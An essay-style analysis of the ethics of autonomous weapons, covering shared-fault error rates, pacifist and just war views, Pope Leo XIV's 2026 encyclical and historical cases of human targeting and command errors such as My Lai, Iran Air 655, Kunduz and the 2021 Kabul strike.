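An invented example shows what a comparison of error rates can miss. Over 1,000 engagements, soldiers wrongly attack in 6 per cent and a machine in 2 per cent, which makes 60 wrongful attacks against 20. Now add a chance, p, that every unit shares a fault that makes all 1,000 attacks wrong. The cause might be a bad software update, a target category that is too broad, or a trick the enemy has discovered. The expected number of wrongful attacks by the machines is then

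20(1 − p) + 1,000p.

| Chance of a shared fault (p) | Expected wrongful attacks by machines | By soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 60 |
| 1% | 29.8 | 60 |
| 2% | 39.6 | 60 |
| About 4.1% | 60 | 60 |
| 10% | 118 | 60 |

With a 2 per cent chance of a shared fault, the machines still do better on average, but they lose their advantage at about 4.1 per cent. Making them more accurate raises that threshold surprisingly little. If engineers removed every error except those caused by a shared fault, the expected number of errors would be 1,000p, where p is the chance of such a fault, and soldiers would still do better once p rose above 6 per cent.

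Shared faults are also much harder to measure. A thousand trials give a good estimate of a 2 per cent error rate. But if every trial uses the same software in similar terrain, the thousand trials are little better than one at detecting a fault that appears only in different terrain. Averages also hide how bad the worst case could be. If soldiers make their mistakes independently, they will nearly always make between 45 and 75 wrongful attacks in total. With p at 2 per cent, the machines will make either about 20 or 1,000. A government could reasonably refuse that gamble even though the machines would make fewer wrongful attacks on average.

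The example is unfavourable to machines partly because it assumes that nobody notices the fault. If a commander stopped the machines after 100 wrongful attacks and soldiers took over the other 900 engagements, there would be 100 + 54 = 154 wrongful attacks, and the machines would keep their advantage until p reached about 30 per cent. Detecting faults early may therefore be worth more than improving accuracy further. Detection requires somebody to check independently who died, because software that mistakes civilians for fighters will record its errors as successes.

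The example also leaves out the faults that soldiers share, which can arise when a whole army receives an unlawful order or a target for the number of enemy killed. Some soldiers may refuse such an order, which limits the damage, but a fair comparison would need a figure for these shared faults too.

Howard wants governments to test weapons under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which already requires states to review whether a new weapon would break international law. Each test would depend on the weapon's task. A missile that targets tanks in a set area must distinguish them from passenger cars, whereas a robot sentry at a checkpoint must make much finer distinctions. Such tests should catch many ordinary errors, but would catch a shared fault only if the testers happened to try the conditions that trigger it. Howard would also leave each state to certify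 its own weapons.

### Cold violence

Renic and Schwarz's objection in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) centres on faults that people share. They accept that soldiers murder out of rage and fear. But some of the worst killing in history was calm and orderly, and removing emotion doesn't prevent that kind. In the Second Boer War, the British swept the countryside in drives organised like a sporting shoot, counted a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded, and uprooted the civilian population. Nazi camps classified prisoners by the colour of a cloth triangle. The Vietnam body counts are another example.

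Renic and Schwarz use three processes described by the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how autonomous weapons weaken restraint, though they say explicitly that such weapons are not morally close to genocide. An order from a legitimate authority makes people more willing to accept violence. Routine divides the work into small tasks, so people rarely ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation leads people to treat victims as though moral rules didn't protect them.

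They argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three. Operators defer to a computer they don't fully understand, designers and commanders each handle a fragment of the task, and the software represents a person as a pattern of data. Their closest example is the American drone programme, which officials first justified as a way to kill confirmed, high-level terrorists. The standards slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that the machinery had become too easy to use and that he'd had to impose reforms.

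Schwarz, in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), adds that AI's emphasis on speed is incompatible with moral deliberation. She also objects to treating ethics as an optimisation problem, because once acceptable civilian harm becomes a variable in a workflow, people can adjust it to suit their aims. The governor's table of acceptable damage is close to what she has in mind. She argues that those who decide to kill must wrestle with the moral weight of that decision, and that no calculation can relieve them of it.

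These cases show that removing anger isn't enough to make war humane, which is a serious problem for anyone who argues for delegation mainly because robots lack emotion. They don't show that machines would be worse than people, because people did the killing in all of them. A human crew flew each American drone. Howard reports that drone operators often watch their targets for hours and suffer high rates of post-traumatic stress, so at least some of them still see their targets as human beings. One of his students suggested that if remote warfare dehumanises the operator, the remedy might be to take the operator out of the loop.

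Arkin lists the motives that lead people to kill civilians, such as revenge, plunder and the wish to destroy an ethnic group, and calls them alien to artificial intelligence. That is probably true, but a government intent on genocide could still use weapons that have no such motive. A government planning a massacre currently needs thousands of people to take part, and some may refuse. The government would also write the constraints for its weapons' ethical governor. Arkin's design therefore offers almost no protection against a criminal state, though it could restrain a vengeful platoon in a decent army.

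### The defenders' reply

The dispute continued in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, where the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller had argued that autonomous weapons would eventually make war more humane. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, replied that he compared real soldiers with imaginary machines, and called his confidence "an article of faith". His claim that machines could tell real guns from fake ones relied on a figure of nearly 95 per cent from a company's promotional video for a scanner in shopping malls and hotels. Battlefields are far messier, and small differences from the training data can cause errors.

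Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that people should distrust manufacturers' claims. He argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the army can prove that the weapon would comply with the law there at least as well as soldiers would. This standard depends on how well soldiers perform, not on a fixed level of accuracy. Weapons might meet it soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a crowded city.

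He then argues that the complaints about data and testing also apply to soldiers. They have biases, and no exercise can prepare them for everything they will meet. An army can run a machine through far more simulated battles than a person, and training can't give recruits a realistic fear of death. This is a good answer on ordinary errors but a weaker one on faults that many machines share, since thousands of soldiers with different biases won't usually all fail on the same day.

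Heller also thinks the law of war suits machines better than critics admit, because it mostly depends on what an observer can see. A uniformed soldier is a lawful target whatever he intends, and he surrenders by raising his hands or a white flag. A civilian who steals weapons from a base is an awkward case for this view, because his protection depends on why he is stealing them. Heller accepts that some situations where civilians may be taking part in the fighting will need human judgement.

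He complains that Schwarz and Renic never explain why machines that don't understand death would make war more violent. *Crimes of Dispassion* does offer an explanation, based on Kelman's three processes. Researchers could check it against evidence, such as whether armies that adopt these systems gradually widen their target categories or question fewer strikes than before.

Much else in the defenders' case also depends on empirical questions: how often soldiers attack the wrong people, how often a particular weapon does so under the same conditions, how likely a shared fault is, and how quickly anyone would notice it. Riesen says that whether machines can reliably carry out judgements people made in advance is an empirical question too. Marta Bo, another of Heller's critics, objects that errors are hard to compare without statistics on human targeting mistakes. Heller calls this a legitimate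 concern, since no experiment can fully reproduce combat, but he points to studies of decision-making under stress and to statistics on soldiers' shooting accuracy and on misidentification in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Other premises are moral, and no trial could test them, such as Riesen's view that it is better to spread blame thinly, and Schwarz and Renic's view that a machine should not decide whom to kill, however few mistakes it makes. Heller says that his own position is falsifiable and theirs isn't, and he promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines never come to obey the law better than soldiers. Evidence could disprove his prediction about machines, but not his premise that the choice between machines and soldiers should depend on which causes less death and suffering.

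## Where pacifists and non-pacifists differ

Heller compares soldiers with machines and would choose whichever kills fewer people wrongly. Pacifists would add the option of not attacking anybody. But people's views on war do not always predict their views on military AI. One self-described pacifist has declined to support a ban on killer robots, and Sparrow, who argues from just war theory, wants a treaty against them.

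### What different pacifists object to

An absolute pacifist holds that war is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pacifism* cites the philosopher Michael Allen Fox, who accepts that his view rules out even military action to protect people whose human rights are under systematic attack. Some absolute pacifists would use force to save their own lives and reject only the organised killing of war, while others wouldn't use force even then. Many are pacifists on religious grounds. Others appeal to a duty not to kill, which they don't think good results can override.

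On this view, neither the captain nor a machine should bomb the yard below the family's flat. *A Pacifist Perspective on the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2022), a conference paper, criticises other opponents of autonomous weapons on this basis. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition launched in 2013, objects that delegating killing to machines violates human dignity. The paper argues that this objection risks implying that there is something dignified about humans deciding to kill each other. It places the campaign in a long history of attempts to make war more humane, which the historian Samuel Moyn thinks have helped to prolong war.

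An absolute pacifist could still support the ban the campaign wants, just as someone who opposes every execution can campaign against the cruellest method without approving of the others. But he couldn't accept the campaign's usual reason for the ban, because he doesn't think a killing is any better when a human decides on it.

Consequentialist pacifists object to war because of its consequences. They usually defend a general rule against war because they think following it will do more good over time than judging each war separately. The evidence is disputed. The historian Ian Bickerton concluded that the wars of the past 200 years were rarely worth their costs, while the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that careful use of military power has done some good in recent decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a fair assessment would compare war with organised nonviolent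 resistance, since few pacifists recommend doing nothing.

Consequentialism does not require humans to make the decisions. A rule against all wars makes most sense if people are bad at recognising the few worth fighting, so a machine that could recognise them would weaken the case for the rule. But a consequentialist pacifist would also count slower effects, such as arms races and military spending that could have gone to schools, and military AI could make these worse even if it judged each war well.

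A contingent pacifist accepts that a war could in principle be just but thinks that in practice wars don't meet the conditions, or that nobody can know when they do. Most consequentialist pacifists are contingent pacifists. Bertrand Russell, who opposed the First World War but supported the war against Nazi Germany, thought that very few wars were worth fighting and that populations excited by a new war nearly always underestimate its evils. Other contingent pacifists argue that modern weapons, especially aerial bombs, strike soldiers and civilians too indiscriminately for any modern war to be just.

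### What a better judge would change

Three arguments for contingent pacifism each have a premise that technology could make false. Russell's argument relies on human excitement, which software doesn't share. The argument about bombing relies on weapons being inaccurate, and engineers can make them more accurate. The philosopher Robert Holmes argues that "no one is justified in killing on command", which he thinks rules out wars fought by conscripts in a military hierarchy. But an army of robots would need no conscripts, and the robots wouldn't be people ordered to kill.

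A better judge of which wars are just could matter a great deal. Suppose governments consider 20 wars, only two of which would be just. Their leaders recognise a just war nine times out of ten, but they also persuade themselves that half of the unjust ones are just. On average they will fight 1.8 just wars (0.9 × 2) and 9 unjust ones (0.5 × 18). A citizen who knows only that her government has decided to fight should put the chance that its cause is just at 1.8 in 10.8, or about 17 per cent, which is a good reason to refuse to serve.

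Now suppose the leaders follow a machine that recognises just wars equally well but approves only 5 per cent of the unjust ones. They will fight 0.9 unjust wars instead of nine, and the citizen's figure rises to 67 per cent. One in three of the wars the machine approves will still be unjust, because just wars are so rare in this example. If the machine approves only 1 per cent of the unjust wars, the citizen's figure rises to 91 per cent. A contingent pacifist could reasonably still refuse to fight at 67 per cent, but at 91 per cent she would have to explain how much certainty she requires.

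Some contingent pacifists distrust their government's honesty more than its judgement. Andrew Fiala, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, argues that citizens have no good reason to believe what governments tell them about why a war is necessary. A government that would lie about an enemy's weapons could also lie about its software's output, or give the software false reports. More accurate software would help these citizens only if they, or somebody they trusted, could check both the reports it was given and its output.

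Better machines could also strengthen the pacifist case. Sceptical pacifists ask how anybody could know that war was the last resort, since there are many nonviolent methods and a government should try them more than once. A machine that was good at finding compromises would give governments more to try before fighting, so fewer wars would be a last resort.

### Just war theorists, traditional and revisionist

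Non-pacifists disagree about whom soldiers may kill. Traditional just war theorists, most famously Walzer, accept the moral equality of combatants, while revisionists such as Jeff McMahan reject it. In *Killing in War* (2009), McMahan argues that liability to be killed in war depends on responsibility for an unjust threat, as it does in ordinary self-defence. A bank robber can't plead self-defence if he shoots a guard who has drawn a gun on him, and McMahan thinks an invader who shoots a defender is in much the same position.

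A traditionalist can judge how a war is fought separately from why it is fought. Once a government has decided to fight, its weapons have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which they could do without any information about the war's cause. For a revisionist, the cause affects whether each killing is justified. On this view, an aggressor whose drones hit only armed defenders would still wrong nearly everyone they killed. Comparing how often machines and soldiers hit civilians therefore leaves out much of what a revisionist cares about.

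Revisionists also have to ask how responsible each enemy soldier is, and many conscripts had little choice. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that this creates a dilemma. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to be killed, many civilians are liable too, for instance because they paid taxes that funded the war. If it takes a lot, many soldiers aren't liable, and it is hard to see how a war that kills them in large numbers could be just, which leads towards contingent pacifism. A machine could escape the dilemma only by working out why each soldier had joined up, which it can't do from a drone's camera footage.

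McMahan would still keep laws that treat both sides alike, at least for now, because nearly every army believes it is in the right and no impartial court exists to settle the question. A machine that both sides trusted could in principle settle it, but getting a government to accept the verdict would be difficult. A government willing to abandon a war on a machine's advice could already have asked a panel of foreign judges.

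Robots also undermine the most familiar justification for killing soldiers, that they will otherwise kill you, because a robot has no life to defend. If an enemy soldier shoots at a robot in an empty field, he threatens only equipment, so someone who accepts killing only in defence of life couldn't let the robot shoot back. The same person might let it defend a hospital full of patients.

Taken on their own, the positions have these implications:

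| Position | Deciding whether to fight | Deciding whom to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute pacifism | Nobody may choose war, whether human or machine | Every attack is wrong, however accurate |
| Consequentialist pacifism | A machine could decide if that led to less harm over time | Depends on total harm, including any extra wars |
| Contingent pacifism | A better judge would weaken the objection if people could check it | More accurate weapons would weaken the objection |
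| Traditional just war theory | Only a legitimate authority may decide | Delegation is possible if the machine can follow the rules |
| Revisionist just war theory | The cause must be just before any attack can be | Accuracy is not enough if the cause is unjust or the target is not responsible |

People who hold any of these views may have other reasons to object to delegation. For example, a traditionalist who thinks victims deserve to have a human make the decision would reject delegation even if the machine followed every rule.

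### Pacifist robots and pacifist weapons

In a 2013 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology*, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that autonomous robots should be pacifists, if people build them at all. Other writers had focused on whether armed robots could obey the laws of war and make war more humane. Tonkens granted that they might do both, but he thought neither would make up for the harm of modern war. In his view, people ought to be pacifists, and because they choose a robot's values, they would violate that duty by building one to kill. He concluded that any autonomous robots people build should not intentionally kill human beings, take part in war or promote it.

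Anyone who thinks some wars are just will reject Tonkens's starting point, but could still accept his conclusion. A long tradition expects pacifism only of people in certain roles. Aquinas, for example, barred the clergy from killing but allowed laymen to fight. A just war theorist might likewise expect pacifism of robots, because a fault could spread to thousands of copies or because a robot never needs to kill to save itself.

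It also matters which kind of pacifist the robot is. A contingently pacifist robot would have to judge every war before deciding whether to help, so its makers would be giving it a veto over the decision to fight. It might rightly refuse to invade a neighbour, but it might also wrongly refuse to defend its own country. An absolutely pacifist robot would not make this judgement, because its makers would already have decided that it should never help in a war. It would therefore be no use even in a just war.

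In 2017 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote a Guardian article explaining why he, as a pacifist, didn't support the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He worried that a ban might do unintended harm, according to his university's notice of the article, Fulton Schools' *I'm a pacifist, so why don't I support the Campaign*. A pacifist can consistently hold this view, because opposing war doesn't settle which policies would reduce it. A ban that restrained only careful governments and left the weapons to reckless ones could lead to more deaths. Whether it would is an empirical question that an absolute pacifist needs answered as much as anyone.

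Henschke (2017), in *Weapons for pacifism*, argues that a pacifist weapon is not a contradiction in terms. He begins with value sensitive design, an approach based on the idea that the design of a technology is never neutral between values. He suggests that because war does so much harm, there may be a duty to design weapons that serve pacifist values. He applies this to nuclear weapons, cyberweapons, "warbots" and a space defence system like the American "Star Wars" programme, and finds that their designs relate to pacifism in very different ways.

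A missile shield could stop an attack without killing anyone, and a cyberweapon might switch off a radar station, but nuclear weapons can prevent a war only by threatening to kill millions. Most pacifists would deny that such a threat produces real peace, because the hostility remains. A consequentialist pacifist could accept nuclear weapons if deterrence reliably worked, but an absolute pacifist couldn't accept being ready to use them. Even a missile shield might do harm if it made the country behind it feel safe enough to attack others.

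### Would robot armies mean fewer wars?

Most defenders of autonomous weapons expect them to make wars less cruel. Arandjelović goes further. He thinks they would lead to fewer and less deadly wars, and that people who care about world peace may have reason to want these weapons.

He expects the technology to spread among the major powers because researchers publish much of it openly and states spy on each other. If two powers both have robot armies, neither will send people to fight, so no soldiers will die, and he thinks the fighting will achieve very little. If only one side has robots, both can see who would win, and the weaker side would be "nothing short of insane" to fight.

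Arandjelović concedes that a powerful state could then occupy a weaker one without a fight. He calls that undesirable, but argues that a war would end in the same occupation after many more deaths. He also expects most states not to try it, because they care about their international reputation.

The argument about equal powers holds only if the loser would accept the result. Peter of Aragon and Charles of Anjou agreed to settle their war with a hundred knights each, but neither would be bound by it. A government that has lost all its robots still has cities, and the winner can threaten them with its remaining robots. The two governments might foresee a stalemate and stay at peace, but then deterrence keeps the peace, as it did between nuclear powers without robots.

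A larger problem with his argument about unequal powers is that weaker countries have often fought stronger ones. Finland resisted the Soviet Union in 1939 and lost territory, but kept its independence. In 2022 many observers expected Russia to take Kyiv within days, but it didn't. Even when both sides agree about who is stronger, the weaker one may fight because it can make an occupation too hard to maintain. If every weak state gave in immediately, conquest would become easier, and more states might attempt it.

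Arandjelović counts the battlefield deaths that a surrender would prevent, but an occupier can keep killing people afterwards. Jean-Jacques Rousseau compared peace under an absolute ruler to the peace Ulysses's companions had in the Cyclops's cave while they waited their turn to be eaten. Just war theorists make the same objection when they argue that some rights are worth fighting for.

Most pacifists want people to resist injustice by nonviolent means, and they point to Lithuania in 1990–91, where unarmed civilians turned back Soviet troops. Such resistance works partly because soldiers can be unwilling to fire on a crowd, and officers know it. An autonomous weapon would fire if programmed to, so a robot army could weaken the main alternative that pacifists offer to war. This ought to give them a further reason for concern, even if such an army meant fewer battles.

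### Pope Leo's encyclical

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter setting out Church teaching, much of it about AI. In paragraph 192 he writes that just war theory, which has too often been used to justify any kind of war, "is now outdated". He says this "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense", and adds that humanity has better tools for resolving conflicts, such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness. *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

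Leo's reasons are those of a contingent pacifist, because they concern how leaders have used just war theory and what alternatives now exist. An absolute pacifist wouldn't call the theory outdated, because he thinks it was never right. Leo also cites a passage in which his predecessor, Francis, observed that governments had claimed a justification for every war of recent decades. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope, in encyclical, affirms right of self-defense, says just war theory outdated* (2026), Francis also warned in that passage that people stretch the right of legitimate defence to cover preventive attacks.

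In the encyclical's paragraphs on weapons (197 to 200), Leo predicts that AI will make conflict faster and more impersonal, lower the threshold for violence and reduce victims to data. In paragraph 198 he rules out delegation: "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". He argues that moral judgement can't be reduced to calculation because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. Going to war is both lethal and irreversible, so the rule applies to the ends of war as well as the means.

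In *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), the American bishops' conference (USCCB) summarises the practical demands of paragraph 200. A person must always be accountable, within a clear chain of responsibility. Lethal force must remain under the control of self-aware, responsible humans. Countries must agree on a shared framework to slow the arms race and protect civilians. The bishops also warn that machines may make war seem to require little sacrifice, and so make it easier to start, which is the opposite of Arandjelović's prediction.

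Leo would have to withdraw his prediction that AI lowers the threshold for war if evidence showed otherwise, but his claim about conscience doesn't depend on how well a machine performs. This difference matters because part of his complaint about just war theory is that biased leaders misapply it, and a machine might apply the same conditions with less bias. In paragraph 198, he rules that out as a reason to let the machine decide.

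Leo does favour instilling values in AI. That is consistent with the ban on AI making lethal decisions, because values can matter even in a system that cannot order an attack. A model with good values might warn a minister that his case for war is weak, or refuse to help plan a massacre.

### Catholic replies

Catholics disagree about how much paragraph 192 changed. Zokovitch, a former leader of the American branch of the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi, reads it as denying that any war today can be just (*Pope Leo just war theory is outdated*, 2026). Cardinal Blase Cupich of Chicago, an ally of the pope, was more cautious. He told Reuters that the theory "was always meant to be a restraint, not a permission slip" (The Straits Times, *Spurning just war, Pope Leo ends Catholic 'permission slip' for conflicts*). Anna Rowlands, a British academic who helped present the encyclical, took it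 to mean that the theory needs a place among wider criteria for building peace.

Others doubt that Leo rejected just war theory. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* argues that he uses just war criteria himself when he assesses new technology, and reports that the philosophers Gregory Reichberg and Edward Feser agree. Paragraph 200 supports this reading, since its demands for a chain of responsibility and protection for civilians are close to the old rules on authority and distinction. The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026) notes that he leaves open when self-defence in the strictest sense permits armed force. Answering that question requires judging whether there was really an attack, whether force was the last resort and how much harm is too much, which are most of the conditions that just war theorists started with.

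The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 with surprise American and Israeli air strikes, had already tested just war theory. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, invoked the theory to defend the war, while Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington cited Augustine's principles in calling it "morally illegitimate". The Catholic magazine *America* complains that Vance mentioned the theory without attending to its principles. If so, he misused it. That doesn't by itself make the theory false, but a theory that is easy to misuse may be a poor guide to public decisions. The older principles had helped McElroy make his case against the war in April, but in September his article *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition* (McElroy, 2026) welcomed the Church's move towards nonviolence and peace-building.

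When Francis made similar remarks in 2022, George Weigel, a conservative Catholic writer, objected that just war thinking rests on natural moral law, which politics and technology can't change. Commonweal quotes him as adding that the implications of those truths evolve. That leaves room for Leo's view, because the conditions for a just war could be permanently true even if modern weapons and better diplomacy meant that almost no war met them. Feser finds a precedent for Leo's criticism in Alfredo Ottaviani, a very conservative churchman, in the late 1940s, which makes it harder to call the criticism a liberal novelty.

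John Rist, a historian of the early Church, defends the just-war tradition more directly. In National Catholic Register's *From Augustine to Auschwitz*, he argues that history from the fall of Rome to the Second World War shows the need for moral clarity about war. The Week's *Is the Catholic Church’s just-war theory obsolete?* reported in November that Rist grants all wars are bad, but thinks fighting is sometimes "necessary and therefore just" and that the alternative can be appeasing the wicked. The Church was reviewing its doctrine by then. Eli McCarthy, by contrast, argued that the existing theory fails to train peacemakers and makes wars more likely to continue.

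Rist's examples are a problem for anyone who thinks dialogue would always have worked, but they don't show that leaders can recognise such cases in time. They also have no bearing on who or what should choose the targets. A Catholic could accept everything Rist says about the war against Hitler and still agree with Leo that no machine should make lethal decisions.

Albert, a Catholic professor of security studies, disagrees with Leo about both war and weapons. He doubts that just war theory is outdated, and argues that democracies must be ready to use AI responsibly in war to protect the human dignity that Leo defends. He wants them to keep developing military AI, with much stronger guardrails. His argument assumes that adversaries would exploit a democracy's restraint, and Leo would answer that the same fear drives both sides of an arms race. They could agree on many of the guardrails, but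 not on letting a machine make the final decision to kill.

### Whether the two disagreements line up

Absolute pacifists must reject weapons that kill, whether or not a human makes the decision. For everyone else, views about war don't settle views about automation. People who accept war use the same theory to argue for and against killer robots. Simpson and Müller defend the robots using just war theorists' understanding of rights, under which many small benefits can't simply add up to justify wronging one person. They chose this basis because Sparrow's argument against the robots makes the same assumptions. Pacifists also disagree with each other. Tonkens would allow no robot to fight, while Kambhampati wouldn't support a campaign to ban robots that do.

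Whether someone would still object to a machine that made no mistakes is a better guide to their view of automation than whether they are a pacifist. Leo would still object, and so would Skerker and colleagues, who think soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to moral equals. Skerker and colleagues explain why soldiers may kill each other, while Leo calls the theory behind that permission outdated, but they agree that a machine shouldn't do the killing. If machines stopped hitting the wrong people, a pacifist who opposes war because bombs hit the wrong people would have to find another reason to object or accept Heller's case for using the machines.

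## The record of human error in command

Heller's (2023) case for using machines depends on how often people attack the wrong targets. He argues that critics of autonomous weapons imagine an ideal soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real commanders have shot down an airliner, shelled a hospital and gone to war over an attack that never happened.

Official inquiries are the best evidence on human error in command. A commander may get the facts wrong, or he may know the facts and care too little about the people he is going to kill. Sometimes the organisation around him fails, for instance by not giving him a list of hospitals. The kind of mistake matters because better software would help most with mistakes of fact.

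### Deciding to fight

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary decided to crush Serbia, and Germany promised its support even if that meant war with Russia. German leaders hoped that Russia would back down and that Britain would stay out. They were wrong about both, but they knew they might be, so the factual mistake doesn't excuse them. They made a moral judgement that helping an ally win a quarrel in the Balkans was worth the risk of a European war.

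Institutions then made the war harder to stop. On 28 July Kaiser Wilhelm II read Serbia's conciliatory reply to an Austrian ultimatum and wrote that it removed every reason for war. His chancellor weakened Wilhelm's proposal for a compromise before passing it on, and Austria declared war that day. On 1 August a false report suggested Britain might keep France neutral, and Wilhelm wanted to send his whole army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him this was impossible because the army had prepared only to attack France first. No neutral inquiry examined these decisions. A commission of the victors blamed Germany and its allies in 1919, and historians still disagree about how to divide the blame.

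On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer mistakenly reported a second attack and fired at radar contacts in the dark. Captain John Herrick, who commanded both ships, soon cabled that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and recommended a full evaluation before any further action. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that day, and on 7 August Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia.

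Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, later concluded that there had been no second attack. The agency's analysts had misread some intercepted messages and then held back most of those that contradicted their reading. Hanyok thought they were hiding an honest error, and he found no sign that politicians had told them to. The politicians also misled Congress by calling the attacks unprovoked when the United States was supporting secret raids on the North Vietnamese coast.

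Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into Britain's part in the invasion of Iraq, published in 2016, is a much fuller study of a decision to go to war. The government's main factual error was its belief that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot found that the government had presented this belief with more certainty than the intelligence justified. He also found that war was not a last resort in March 2003, because Britain and its allies had not exhausted the peaceful options. Eight months earlier, Prime Minister Tony Blair had written to President George W. Bush, "I will be with you, whatever." Blair told the inquiry that nobody could have known in advance how badly the occupation would go. Chilcot disagreed, because officials had explicitly warned of fighting between Iraqis and of Iranian interference.

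In each of these cases somebody gave an accurate warning in time. Germany's ambassador in London repeatedly told Berlin that Britain would probably fight, Herrick sent his cable, and British officials described what might follow an invasion. The leaders didn't take this good advice, which weakens the case for adding a better adviser, human or artificial, and strengthens the case for a machine whose verdict would bind them. But leaders who ignore unwelcome warnings are unlikely to agree to be bound, and the machine would get its facts from the same agencies. In August 1964 it would have been given the same selected intercepts as Johnson's advisers.

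### Attacking the wrong people

On 16 March 1968 an American infantry company entered the Vietnamese hamlet of My Lai, expecting to fight a Viet Cong battalion. Its officers believed the civilians would have left for market. The battalion wasn't there and the soldiers met no resistance, but they spent the morning murdering women, children and old men. Lieutenant General William Peers, who led the Army's inquiry, found false intelligence, poor training in the laws of war and officers who tolerated contempt for the Vietnamese. The false intelligence explains why the company arrived ready for a battle, but not why the men kept shooting people who were plainly unarmed.

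Peers also found that officers at every level up to the division had helped conceal the massacre. The unit had reported 128 enemy dead but only three captured weapons, which should have raised suspicion. My Lai is the kind of crime that a machine without anger would be least likely to commit on its own, although a machine told to treat everyone in the hamlet as an enemy might have carried out the same killings faster.

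The shooting down of Iran Air flight 655 was mostly a mistake of fact. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off and flew towards it. The crew thought it was a fighter descending to attack. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators compared the crew's accounts with the ship's recordings, which showed the plane climbing and sending a civilian signal. They blamed stress and the crew's unconscious effort to fit the evidence to their expectations, which Arkin calls "scenario fulfillment".

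The ship's computer therefore had the right answer, which supports Arkin's view that software could prevent some human errors. But it also contributed to the confusion. Later analysts noticed that it had changed the airliner's tracking number and given the old number to an American plane elsewhere, which really was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received data on that plane instead of the airliner.

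The captain also had a reason to fire early, because waiting can be a fatal mistake too. A little over a year before, the crew of the frigate *Stark* had held their fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors.

In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship were looking for a building in Kunduz that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off without the list of protected sites. The coordinates led them to an open field, so they searched for a building that matched a verbal description and settled on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital. The aircraft's targeting system later pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description. Shortly before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the list but failed to notice the match. The attack lasted about half an hour and continued after hospital staff called American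 officials to report it.

Military investigators attributed the Kunduz attack to human errors made worse by failures of procedure and equipment. They also found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but said this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. If there was a moral failure, it was the decision to keep shelling a building from which nobody was shooting.

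American forces carried out a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, while they were evacuating people from the airport. A suicide bomber had struck there a few days earlier, and they expected another attack. They watched an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, from the air for eight hours (The Intercept, 2021). That day he picked up a laptop for his boss and water canisters for his family, and analysts mistook what he loaded into his car for bomb parts, according to GIJN's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*. The missile hit his family's courtyard.

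Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that he blamed "execution errors", poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch.

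Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10* quotes Said as calling the strike team's conclusion "not unreasonable" given what they had, though incorrect. He treats the error as one of fact. But the team also had to judge whether ambiguous errands were enough evidence to fire a missile into a courtyard, which depends on how certain anyone should be before killing a man at his home. Said did recognise that the team was under pressure from the many reports of threats. A machine wouldn't feel that pressure, but if its designers had taught it that loading heavy containers into a car is suspicious, it might have reached the same conclusion in the first hour.

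### Who answered for it

Sparrow worries that if a machine kills the wrong people, nobody will be responsible. People were responsible in all seven of these cases, but courts and armies seldom punished them.

| Case | Deaths | Who was held to account |
|---|---|---|
| July crisis, 1914 | About 9 million soldiers and several million civilians in the war that followed | The victors wanted to try the Kaiser, but the Netherlands refused to hand him over |
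| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Over 58,000 Americans and at least a million Vietnamese in the war that followed | Nobody |
| Iraq, 2003 | 179 British and almost 4,500 American troops; at least 150,000 Iraqis by July 2009 | Nobody; Chilcot criticised ministers and officials but had no power to punish them |
| My Lai, 1968 | Between 347 and 504 | One conviction: Lieutenant William Calley served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest |
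| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Nobody; the United States later paid the families $61.8 million |
| Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | 16 people received administrative penalties, such as reprimands, and none faced criminal charges |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10, including seven children | Nobody |

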